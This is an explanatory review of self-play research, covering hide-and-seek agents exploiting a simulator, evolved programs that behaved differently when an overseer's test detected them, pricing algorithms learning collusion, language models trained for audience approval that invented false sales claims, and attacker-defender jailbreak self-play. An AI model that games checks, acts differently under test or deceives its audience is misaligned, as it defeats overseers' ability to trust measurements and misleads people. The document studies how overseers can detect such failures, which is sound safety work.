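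The rules kept the seekers from moving themselves but let the hiders move them, so the hiders shoved the seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders did the pushing, while the third followed at a distance and quickly fetched a box once the seekers were in the corner.

This game also penalized hiders one point for going too close to the outer wall, but only after the preparation phase. The team tried removing the penalty and extending it.

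| When the penalty applied | Training samples before trapping appeared | How the hiders did it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 35 billion | One hider stayed inside the trap with the seekers |
| After preparation | 70 billion | The hiders got out and left the seekers walled in |
| Throughout the game | 140 billion | The hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers with a long box |

Each time the penalty was extended, the hiders needed twice as much training to learn to trap the seekers, but they always learned to do it. Two seekers in a corner are much easier to enclose with seven boxes than a large square of food is, and the penalty did not change that. An overseer who checked the harshest version after 100 billion samples could easily have thought the penalty had worked. Fixing the seekers to the floor during preparation would have prevented the strategy.

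A change to the rules can also change the agents' strategy. In another variant, hiders earned extra reward for eating food, and each pellet they ate reappeared elsewhere in a central square. When the square was a sixth as wide as the arena, the hiders learned to enclose all of it after 15 billion samples. When it was a fifth as wide, they needed 45 billion. When it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves.

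### Variety and the number of strategies

Baker and colleagues also tested how much the strategies depended on variety in the training games. They kept the batch size constant and made the arena progressively more uniform.

| Agents per team | Boxes | Box shapes | Starting positions | Inner and outer walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | Random | 6 |
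| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1–3 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3–9 | Random | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7 | Fixed | Fixed | None | 2 |

Baker and colleagues conclude that randomisation helps new strategies emerge. But the first six stages include surfing, so the settings that produced the most tool use also produced the exploit. They list surfing both as one of their six emergent strategies and as an unwanted behaviour that future environments should avoid, which means that measuring success by the number of stages would count an exploit as progress.

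Simplifying the arena did not reliably make the agents better behaved either. In two of the settings without walls, the hiders ran away carrying boxes as shields, much as they had run away in the early versions. The setting with four stages looks like the best compromise because it kept forts and ramps without surfing, though surfing might still have appeared with more training. The movement rule was the same as in the standard run, which also spent a long time at four stages before surfing appeared.

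The table is weaker evidence that variety matters than it first seems. With walls present, fixing the team size and the boxes made no difference to the number of stages. The number fell sharply when the researchers removed the walls, which took away both a useful object and a source of variety. A hider with a wall behind it needs fewer boxes to build a fort. A test with walls that never moved would have separated the effect of variety from the effect of having walls.

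The closest match to such a row is a simpler arena called *quadrant*, where the inner walls are fixed and only the doors move. It has one corner room, two boxes and one ramp. Agents there reached the first four stages. They can't lock the ramp in this version, so the hiders drag it into the room and block the doors with the boxes, which leaves the seekers no ramp to climb or box to ride. Surfing is therefore absent for reasons unrelated to variety. In other arenas, an overseer could also check which objects each defence leaves within the other side's reach.

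### What the team's measurements showed

The reward measured each side only relative to the other, so a flat curve could mean that both sides were improving or that neither was. Ratings such as Elo can show that new versions beat old ones but, as Baker and colleagues note, not whether the improvement comes from a new skill or from refining an old one.

The team therefore recorded how far boxes and ramps moved, and how many of them the agents locked, both during preparation and over the rest of the game. Several stages showed up in these measurements. When hiders began building forts, they moved and locked far more boxes during preparation, and when seekers learned to use ramps, the ramps moved more in the main part of the game. Surfing raised box movement only slightly. The hiders' response to surfing was easier to notice, because they locked more boxes during preparation, but it came some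 70 or 80 million games later.

How much agents move an object is also a poor guide to what they are doing with it, because a high total can come from building a well-planned fort or from pushing boxes around aimlessly. For comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents that were rewarded for reaching unfamiliar situations and not for winning. These agents moved boxes most when the reward depended only on the boxes' positions, yet OpenAI's post about the experiment describes their behaviour as seemingly undirected.

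The team also retrained its hide-and-seek agents on each of five new tasks and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents trained to seek novelty. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the novelty-seekers at counting boxes that had gone out of sight. At building a shelter around a cylinder, the task most like their own game, they reached the same level as the agents that started from scratch but took slightly longer.

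An overseer could not have used these tests to identify which strategies the agents had learned. Performance on the lock-and-return task rose with each stage and was 20% higher at the last than at the first. But on the two building tasks, agents from the running-and-chasing stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with hide-and-seek to carry over. The shelter result suggests that the training prepared agents for one niche rather than teaching them to solve unfamiliar problems, a question that Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, raised about such work in Quanta Magazine.

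With hindsight, simple checks would have caught most of the exploits, but probably not surfing.

| Exploit | Would a simple check have flagged it? |
|---|---|
| Running away behind a wall | Yes. The hiders' distance from the centre keeps growing, and they never lose |
| Pushing ramps through the wall | Yes, if it looks for objects outside the arena. Ramp movement alone would not do, because ordinary ramp defence raises it too |
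| Trapping the seekers | Yes. Seekers change position during a phase in which they cannot move |
| Box surfing | Probably not. Every object stays where the rules allow it to be, and boxes move in ordinary play too |

A designer could have written the successful checks before training, because they test things everyone took for granted, such as walls keeping objects in. A check for surfing would have to detect agents that speed up without touching the floor. Anyone who thought of that would already have spotted the loose movement rule and could have fixed it. But surfing is obvious to a person watching a game where it happens. Baker and colleagues expect that judging agents by watching them will become intractable as environments grow, but in their own experiment the alternatives were not yet good enough to replace it.

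### Later versions of the experiment

The main results average only three training runs, too few to estimate how often surfing would appear or how much its timing would vary. All six stages, including surfing, also appeared with one agent per team, with a fixed set of boxes, and with a separate network for each agent, so surfing did not depend on one particular configuration. But all of these runs used the same simulator and the same movement rule, so they provide little evidence about how common such exploits are in other environments.

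Baker and colleagues think that this game probably has no strategies beyond the six. They had thought the same about the first four.

Two later studies, which share an author, Yi Wu, with the original, repeated part of the progression. Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *SRL*, reran the game with the same environment, network and learning settings on a faster training system, and reached ramp defence up to five times sooner. In an arena twice the size, the same hardware took almost twice as long. They used ramp defence as the endpoint, so their work supports the first four stages but does not test surfing.

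Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning*, used a version of the quadrant arena with one box and one ramp. Most of their games resumed from saved positions where the agents seemed to have the most left to learn, instead of starting from the beginning. For example, while the hiders were learning to build forts, many games began with them already inside the room. All four stages appeared with half the samples that ordinary self-play needed. The number of games before a strategy appears therefore depends heavily on where games start, so an overseer can't assume that a strategy will take as many games to appear in other setups as it did in OpenAI's.

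A looser replication produced new exploits. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, used flying agents, and the hiders had to block doors and windows. Some seekers passed through walls by hitting them at high speed, and some hiders wedged themselves into corners to avoid a penalty for collisions. Kamal and colleagues report that shelters appeared after 2.3 million steps, compared with about 6 billion in the original. They give the original figure as 25 million, but that number counts whole games. They also rewarded hiders directly for closing each opening, so their agents did not have to discover that shelters were useful.

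*AgentGarten* (2026) put a pretrained AI model into a version of the game with one hider and one seeker. The agents saw the arena through generated first-person images and acted by writing short programs. After every five games, each side reviewed them and added notes for its next attempts. Hiders were building shelters within about 20 games, and seekers were using ramps to cross walls within about 50. *AgentGarten* cautions against directly comparing these numbers with the millions of games in the 2019 experiment, because its agents already knew about objects and tools. They may also have known about the original experiment, which had been public for years. Even so, an overseer would have had only a few dozen games to notice a new strategy.

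## Other learners trained against each other

Learners in other competitions, from board games to price-setting and advertising, have also found strategies that nobody planned, as the agents in OpenAI's simulator did with box surfing. The evidence ranges from anecdotes to measured experiments.

### Stories from simulated evolution

In 1997, students in an AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. Most searched through possible moves, but one was a neural network trained by simulated evolution. It evolved to open with a move extremely far away, which won many games because the opposing programs enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes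 this story along with 31 others.

Most of the opponents did not learn, so this was not quite coevolution. An opponent that was still evolving would have gained a great deal by handling distant moves without crashing.

Another story in the collection is closer to self-play. Small robots with blue lights had to find food and avoid poison. Both were marked by red lights, which the robots could tell apart only up close. Some robots evolved to treat blue as a sign of food, and competing robots then evolved to shine blue at the poison. In other runs, the researchers expected competing robots to keep their lights off near food. Some lit up anyway, but drove behind the food so that the others couldn't see them.

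In a third case, digital organisms adapted to an overseer's test. Charles Ofria was studying these organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and eliminated the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat for a while and then rose again. The test always used the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

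Ofria then varied the test inputs to match those in the normal environment. The organisms evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and if it passed, its descendants could copy themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing any organism that outpaced its ancestors. The first two tests failed because survival depended on passing them, so evolution favoured organisms that could.

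These stories do not show how often such surprises happen. Lehman and colleagues asked for anecdotes on mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Uneventful runs and exploits that nobody noticed could not be included. The diversity of the stories shows that many kinds of system can produce such surprises. Lehman and colleagues say it highlights how common they are, but working out a rate would require counting all the runs.

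The collection also can't show that competition makes exploits more likely, since many of its stories involve no opponent. In one, simulated creatures selected for speed evolved to be tall and fall over.

### Wrestlers and penalty takers

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained simulated bodies against each other in the physics simulator later used for hide-and-seek. The contests included sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. The winner typically received 1,000 points and the loser lost 1,000.

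The agents learned to knock opponents over with their heads, duck under a raised arm, and feint left and right before a kick. One wrestler learned to charge, and its opponent learned to step aside at the edge of the ring. None of these moves earned points by itself. Bansal and colleagues wanted complex behaviour, so these are legal strategies rather than exploits. The descriptions come from videos, and different random seeds often produced different behaviour, so these reports have some of the limits of anecdotes.

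The experiments also produced unwanted behaviour, caused by a badly chosen reward rather than by competition. Untrained agents almost never win by moving at random, so at first they earned extra points for basics such as staying upright. This bonus normally faded out over the first 10–15% of training. When the researchers kept it throughout, the wrestlers learned only to stand and move towards the middle of the ring, and the kickers carried the ball towards the goal. Competition removed these strategies in agents whose bonus had faded out, and those agents beat the others by a clear margin.

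But several of the failures from the small models reappeared. When agents trained only against the latest version of their opponent, one side pulled ahead early and the other never recovered. Agents trained for a very long time against one partner did well against it but poorly against agents from other runs. Bansal and colleagues therefore compared four ways of choosing training opponents in sumo, for both a two-legged humanoid and a four-legged "ant", and then had the trained agents fight each other.

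| Opponents during training | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest version only | 25% | 53% | 34% | 41% |
| Newest fifth of versions | 40% | 40% | 36% | 42% |
| Newest half of versions | 63% | 17% | 36% | 41% |
| All versions | 35% | 54% | 50% | 32% |

Training against only the latest version gave the fewest wins for both the humanoid and the ant, but the best alternative differed between them. Bansal and colleagues suspect this is because an untrained humanoid falls over within a few steps, while an untrained ant in a small ring is still a useful opponent. The experiment appears to have used one training run for each entry, so luck may explain some of the differences.

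### Pricing programs that learned to charge more

Most of the contests described so far are roughly zero-sum, but two competing shops both earn more if both charge more. Economists call it *collusion* when firms keep prices above the competitive level by rewarding each other for high prices and punishing price cuts.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether learning programs would do this without instructions. Two programs repeatedly set prices for similar products that cost 1 to make. Each chose from 15 prices and knew only what both had charged in the previous period. They could not communicate. The demand formula gives these profits per period:

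| Program A's price | Program B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 1.93 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 1.78 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 1.60 | 1.78 | 0.36 | 0.22 |

At a shared price of 1.78, either program could earn about 10% more for one period by cutting its price to 1.60. A high price can therefore last only if the programs don't learn this or if a cut later loses them more profit than it gained.

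The programs used *Q-learning*, which keeps a table of how much each action is worth in each situation. There were 225 possible pairs of previous prices and 15 possible next prices, which makes 3,375 entries. After each period, a program updated one of them:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the previous pair of prices, $a$ is the price the program chose, $\pi$ is its profit and $s'$ is the new pair of prices. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how fast old estimates change, and $\delta$ sets how much future profit counts. If a price cut leads to a price war, the last term is smaller, which lowers the table's estimate of the cut's value. The programs usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes picked one at random, which they did less often as training went on.

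The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. Across a wide range of learning settings, they gained 70–90% of the extra profit available to a monopoly. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. Programs with no memory of past prices could not punish a price cut, and they earned only modest extra profits.

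#### Did the programs really learn to punish?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of the same kind of program, then switched learning off and tested them in more ways.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price for one period | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Force one program to *raise* its price for one period | The other cuts its price in 94% of pairs |
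| Use a scripted rival that charges a high price until undercut, then a low one forever | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods |
| Pair programs from different training runs | 80% of the price increase disappears |
| Calculate the most profitable plan against the trained partner | It earns 17.5% more on average |

The first result reproduces the original finding, but the others are hard to explain as punishment. A program that cuts its price when a rival raises its price is not specifically deterring price cuts. The last result suggests that prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found a better strategy.

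Calvano and colleagues found that in 92% of sessions, prices eventually returned to the same level from any starting point, and took this as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same in 89% of their pairs, but they argue that if prices return after any disturbance, their return after a cut isn't evidence of a response to cheating. Calvano and colleagues had anticipated a similar objection, pointing out that after a small cut both programs lowered their prices further, which wouldn't happen if prices were only drifting back to rest. But a table whose prices follow no clear pattern could also produce a drop before the recovery, so this doesn't settle the question.

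The price increase is well established. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that the programs also make simple one-period price cuts unprofitable. It's much less clear whether the programs learned a general rule for punishing rivals. Deep-learning programs might differ, since *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports high prices backed by a recognisable pattern of reward and punishment.

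Customers pay more either way, but the explanation affects what a regulator should look for. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can persist without punishment, so tests for punishment can miss them. It also notes that in the United States, high prices set by programs that never communicate are generally lawful.

#### Would this happen in a real market?

Slow learning is one reason for doubt. With typical settings, the original programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years at one price an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used a newer method in which neural networks generalise from one price to similar ones. High prices could emerge within 50,000 periods, or about six years of hourly prices. In 36% of the tests, the rival's response made a one-period deviation unprofitable. Frick counts these as cases where neither program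 could do better, but plans spanning several periods might still be profitable, as they were for Lopes de Moraes and De Losso.

The result also depends on how the programs learn. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning programs that experiment enough do not collude, and there is little evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning. Programs that also estimate what they would have earned at other prices tend to price competitively. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) suggests that the result also depends on the programs changing their prices at the same time. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that, with the same amount of training, the price increase fell from 64% of the gap between competitive and monopoly prices to 23% when programs could choose from 200 prices instead of 15.

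However, adding competitors reduced collusion less than expected. In the original experiments, groups of three programs still gained 64% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn, and groups of four gained 56%. Swapping partners is not a lasting fix either. When Calvano and colleagues paired programs from different runs and let them keep learning, the gain fell from 85% to about 20% but partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods.

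There is some evidence from real markets. Frick describes a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by almost a third when two nearby competitors both adopted pricing software. When only one did, margins did not change significantly. The increase took a couple of years, much less time than the simulations would predict. This is consistent with the programs learning to keep prices high together, but it does not show how they did so.

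### Language models that compete for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote competing messages. Another language model, playing an audience of 20 different people, chose between them, and training reinforced the message the majority preferred. In a second version, called text feedback, the model being trained also learned to predict the audience's comments.

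A separate model checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false claims and other harmful content. The table shows the results for false claims with text feedback. The gain, in percentage points, is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version minus 50%.

| Task | Model | Gain | Messages with false claims before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
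| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

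The size of the effect is easy to exaggerate. The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The 14% is a relative increase, equal to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. Even that is uncertain, because El and Zou ran the checking model three times, and in two of those runs it flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training. The summary's election figures also combine results from different models.

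The social media result for Qwen is much clearer, with posts containing false claims rising from about 17 in 1,024 to 49. But Llama's false claims fell on the same task. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but won hardly any more often. With a different simulated audience, sales misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still increased, but the average change in election disinformation was zero. El and Zou provide good evidence that training for audience approval can make a model less truthful, but not that it reliably does so.

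The set-up helps explain why false claims could win sales. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they could not tell that the silicone was invented. The game also gave rival sellers no way to expose the claim and no reward for doing so.

This is also a limited form of self-play. A model competed with its own alternative messages in a single pass through the training data, while the audience stayed the same. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when a learner competes for a fixed audience's approval, but not whether deception would keep growing as rivals adapted to one another.

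### A language model that attacks and defends

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used self-play to make models safer. One model played both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote a request to make it more likely to fool the defender, and the defender answered it. A separate model judged whether the request and the answer were harmful and whether the defender had refused.

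The defender earned reward when its answers were harmless, and the attacker earned reward when they were harmful. A defender could win by refusing every request, so half the original requests were harmless, and the defender lost reward for refusing them. Both roles could reason privately before writing.

Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, the defender gives a safe answer to every request. If some request got a harmful answer, the attacker could use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. But "safe" means safe according to the judge, and nothing guarantees that training reaches the equilibrium. In practice, training fell well short of it.

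The next table compares versions of Qwen2.5-14B. The attacks come from WildJailbreak, a public collection that also supplied the original requests for training. The last column shows how often another model rated each version's answers above GPT-4o's on ordinary instructions.

| Training | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests answered | Preferred to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 99% | 37% |
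| Defender only, against fixed attacks | 51% | 98% | 23% |
| Self-play | 27% | 96% | 21% |
| Defender only, plus ordinary conversations | 51% | 99% | 36% |
| Self-play, plus ordinary conversations | 37% | 97% | 38% |

Self-play protected the model better than training against fixed attacks, but on its own it made the model much worse at following ordinary instructions. Adding ordinary conversations to the training restored that ability but lost some of the protection. With those conversations included, self-play had no advantage on another collection of attacks, about 10% of which succeeded after either kind of training. An automated attacker that adapted over several messages still succeeded 66% of the time, down from 76%.

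The scores during training would have misled an overseer. The defender that faced fixed attacks soon had a nearly perfect record, while the self-play defender struggled at first and improved slowly. But the fixed-attack defender had learned to handle those particular attacks, and did worse on new ones.

#### Did the attacks stay varied?

Liu and colleagues also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. The attacker used one tactic in 86% of its attacks, often writing about disinformation campaigns regardless of the original request. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%, because the defender learned to resist tactics that worked and the attacker had to try others.

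But a learning opponent was not enough by itself. Self-play without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks. On Qwen2.5-14B, it still produced a defender about as safe as the one trained with private reasoning, so varied attacks may matter less for safety than they seem to. Despite a penalty for refusing harmless requests, the Llama-3.1-8B defender trained without private reasoning answered only 53% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 94% for the full method.

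The defender could also have learned to fool the judge instead of becoming safer. Liu and colleagues checked for this by training with one judge and testing with another, and by using attacks that other models scored. The improvements remained, so the defender probably didn't just exploit one judge, though different judges can make the same mistakes.

### What the learners exploited

The last column of this table shows whether another learner in the same game would have earned more by stopping the strategy.

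| Strategy | What it exploited | How people noticed | Could another learner gain by stopping it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box surfing | The simulator | Watching games | Yes, the hiders |
| Distant tic-tac-toe moves | Opponents' software | An odd opening kept winning | Mostly no, since few opponents learned |
| Feints in sumo and penalty kicks | The opponent | Watching videos | Yes, the opponent |
| High prices | A market where both sellers gain from them | Comparing prices with the competitive level | No |
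| False sales claims | Simulated customers | Checking pitches against product descriptions | No |
| Repeated attacks on a fixed defender | The opponent | Classifying the attacks | No, the defender did not learn |

Competition suppressed strategies only where another learner had a reason and a way to respond, as the hiders did against surfing and the learning defender did against repeated attacks. Buyers in the pricing experiment could only buy less, according to a fixed formula, and the simulated customers never learned to distrust a pitch, so more competition between the sellers would not necessarily have helped. These cases are too few and too different to establish a general rule, but Liu and colleagues' comparison of attackers trained against fixed and learning defenders supports this pattern.

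The learners' scores did not help detect high prices or false claims, because both looked like success. Researchers detected the high prices by comparing them with the competitive price, which they could calculate because they had written the demand formula, and the false claims by checking them against the product descriptions. Neither the competitive price nor the descriptions were part of the reward. An overseer of a real market would usually have the descriptions but not the formula.

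None of these learners trained against human judges, but El and Zou did show people pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This shows that the training worked on people too, but not whether they would have spotted a false claim.

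## Language models that write their own training tasks

A language model that trains on a fixed set of exercises eventually solves most of them and has little left to learn from the rest. Several research groups have therefore had models write the exercises as well as attempt them. Most of these groups work in code or mathematics, where an automatic checker is much harder to fool than simulated customers. But a model learns very little from correctly solving a pointless exercise, and some exercises have no correct answer.

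### The proposer-solver loop

In this kind of self-play, a *proposer* writes tasks and a *solver* attempts them. Often one model plays both roles under different instructions. A typical round has six steps:

1. The proposer writes a task, such as a short Python program and an input for it.
2. A *data gate* decides whether the task may enter training. For example, it might run the program and reject it if it crashes.
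3. The solver attempts the task several times, perhaps by predicting what the program prints.
4. A checker compares each attempt with the right answer, and the solver earns reward for the correct ones.
5. The proposer earns a reward that depends on how the solver did.
6. Training updates both roles, and the next round starts.

The usual proposer reward depends on the *solve rate* $s$, the share of attempts that succeed:

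$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the solve rate is 0.25 and the proposer earns a reward of 0.75. If the solver succeeds only once, the proposer earns 0.875. The proposer earns nothing if the solver fails every attempt, because the task may be impossible, or if it succeeds in all eight, because the task is too easy.

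A proposer that maximises its average reward would aim for tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time, although the formula seems to favour tasks that the solver can only just manage. Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the solver's success rate, so a task that it gets right 5% of the time has a 66% chance of eight failures, and therefore no reward. For a task with true success probability $p$, the average reward is $(1-p) - (1-p)^8$, which is highest when $p$ is about 0.26.

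### Absolute Zero and R-Zero

Much of the later work builds on the system in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which one model both proposes and solves tasks. Each task consists of a program, an input and an output, and the solver must work out one of the three from the other two. The proposer sees some of its past tasks and an instruction to write something different. Running each proposal in Python filters out the broken ones and supplies the right answers.

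A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained without any human-written tasks gained 15.2 percentage points on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. Other coding models, trained on expert-selected tasks, gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment" in which Llama-3.1-8B, trained this way, occasionally wrote worrying chains of thought, and they call for work on safety-aware training. They give no rate, so this is an anecdote and not evidence that self-play causes such reasoning. But the training had no means of discouraging it, because the rewards depended only on answers, task difficulty and formatting. A worrying chain of thought that ended in the right answer still received the full reward.

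*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used two separate copies of a model, one to write problems at the edge of the other's ability and one to solve them. After three rounds of training, the average score on general tests had risen by 3.81 points for Qwen3-8B-Base and 3.65 points for OctoThinker-3B.

Gains like these don't show that the loop is healthy. Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) warn in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* that a proposer's tasks can narrow or become opportunistic without immediately affecting ordinary test scores.

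### What happens without a data gate

Pu, Weng and colleagues (*Survive or Collapse*, 2026) tested how much the gate matters compared with the rewards. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of programs, first in Python and then in a small made-up language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. For example, MAX(ADD(x, y), NEG(x)) is 3 when x is 1 and y is 2. Every valid expression in this language has exactly one value for given inputs, while some Python programs print a different result each time they run.

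The Python gate ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, the system admitted any proposal it could parse.

Pu and colleagues also varied the rewards. The solver earned reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its other attempts. The proposer earned more when the solver did badly, measured against either the true output or the output the proposer had claimed. The table gives accuracy after training for seven of the eight possible combinations.

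| Proposer's reward uses | Solver earns reward for | Gate | Python | Made-up language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Before training* | | | *14%* | *53%* |
| True output | Correct answers | On | 71% | 61% |
| True output | Agreement | On | 67% | 63% |
| Its own claims | Agreement | On | 67% | 60% |
| True output | Correct answers | Off | 0.2% | 50% |
| Its own claims | Correct answers | Off | 0.6% | 58% |
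| True output | Agreement | Off | 0.2% | 38% |
| Its own claims | Agreement | Off | 0.7% | 18% |

In Python, all the gated runs learned, and all the ungated runs produced models far worse than the untrained one. The ungated models' scores also collapsed on two other tests, predicting a program's input and writing code.

In the made-up language, a solver that earned reward for correct answers stayed near its starting level without a gate. Pu and colleagues explain that the language already does the gate's job, because it cannot produce an ambiguous task. Their claim that no reward is enough without a gate therefore applies only where tasks can be ambiguous. (The test had 150 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference between 58% and 60% means nothing.)

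#### How unanimous wrong answers earn full reward

The agreement reward scores each answer by the share of the solver's 16 attempts that gave it. Suppose the right answer is 12, but ten attempts give 21 and six give 12. Each wrong answer earns 10/16, or 0.625, and each right one earns 0.375. Training reinforces answers that score above the group's average, so 21 becomes more common. Once all 16 attempts give 21, each earns the maximum reward of 1. Since they all score the same, the reward no longer pushes the solver towards any other answer.

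Pu and colleagues track this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its average agreement reward. In the example, this gap starts at about 0.16 and ends at 1. In the ungated Python runs with the agreement reward, it reached about 1 within roughly 200 training steps. Zhou found the same kind of gap between a model's own marks and an answer key.

With the gate on, the same reward did little harm, possibly because the tasks had one definite answer. On such tasks, correct reasoning leads separate attempts to the same answer while mistakes lead to different ones, so agreement is a decent proxy for correctness. Ambiguous tasks have no single correct answer, but the solver can still fall into a habit of giving the same one.

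The ungated Python runs that rewarded correct answers failed for another reason. The proposer drifted towards programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or how Python displays decimals, and the solver could not learn to predict them. The proposer's reward may have encouraged this. The paper defines it as one minus the solve rate, even for tasks that are never solved, so a program whose output the solver never predicted would earn the maximum. It would earn nothing under the Absolute Zero rule. The experiment doesn't show whether that rule would have prevented the failure. It might not have, because the solver can still sometimes guess the output of a program that prints one of two results at random.

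#### Faster collapse with a truth-checked proposer

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and there was no gate, Python training collapsed in fewer steps if the proposer was checked against true outputs than if it relied on its own claims. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They think a truth-checked proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for the solver to reach a false consensus.

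This explanation is hard to reconcile with the gated runs, where the solver also trained on clean programs and did not collapse. The incentives suggest a simpler one. A proposer that is checked against the truth earns the most reward when the solver is wrong, and a solver rewarded for agreement is not penalized for being wrong, so neither reward discourages wrong answers. In the made-up language, however, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended with the higher accuracy, 38% against 18%. The paradox comes from one pair of Python runs and needs to be replicated.

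#### A leaking gate

Pu and colleagues then admitted programs that had failed the check, varying the share from 0% to 100%, in a set-up where the solver sought agreement and the proposer relied on its own claims.

The gap between agreement and accuracy on the training tasks changed first. A 5% leak raised it from 0.16 to 0.44, while accuracy on new output-prediction questions barely moved, from 67.4% to 66.8%. That accuracy was still 65.1% at a 20% leak, but only 0.4% at 40%. The average score on a wider mix of tests was 32.9% at a 40% leak, slightly higher than before training, and fell below its starting level only at 70%.

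An overseer who watched only the mixed average would have missed a total collapse on the task the model was practising. The training gap gave much earlier warning, though part of its rise may have come from adding tasks without a stable answer, which lowers measured accuracy even if the solver hasn't changed.

A 5% leak isn't necessarily safe either. In another run, Pu and colleagues kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then opened it by 5%. Its accuracy matched the strict run's until step 400, but by step 450 it was 42%, against 67% for the strict run, and at step 500 it was 48% against 69%. It isn't clear why the same leak did so much more damage here than in the main comparison.

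Even with the strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. The solver relied on old tasks for a while and then stagnated.

### Valid problems that teach nothing

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied much longer runs. They used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, so a wrong proof could never earn reward. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to prove as many of 3,323 theorems as possible. For each theorem the solver had not yet proved, the proposer wrote a simpler related one, and the solver made eight attempts at each.

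When the proposer's reward depended only on the solve rate, its problems degenerated after the models had generated about 4 million outputs. The proposer began to write long statements that joined many claims with "or". These rose from under 10% of its problems to more than 80%, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those of the original theorems. The solver could prove many of them, so the number of usable training problems went up, but the extra problems did not help it prove more of the original theorems. An overseer could easily have mistaken the growing number of usable problems for progress.

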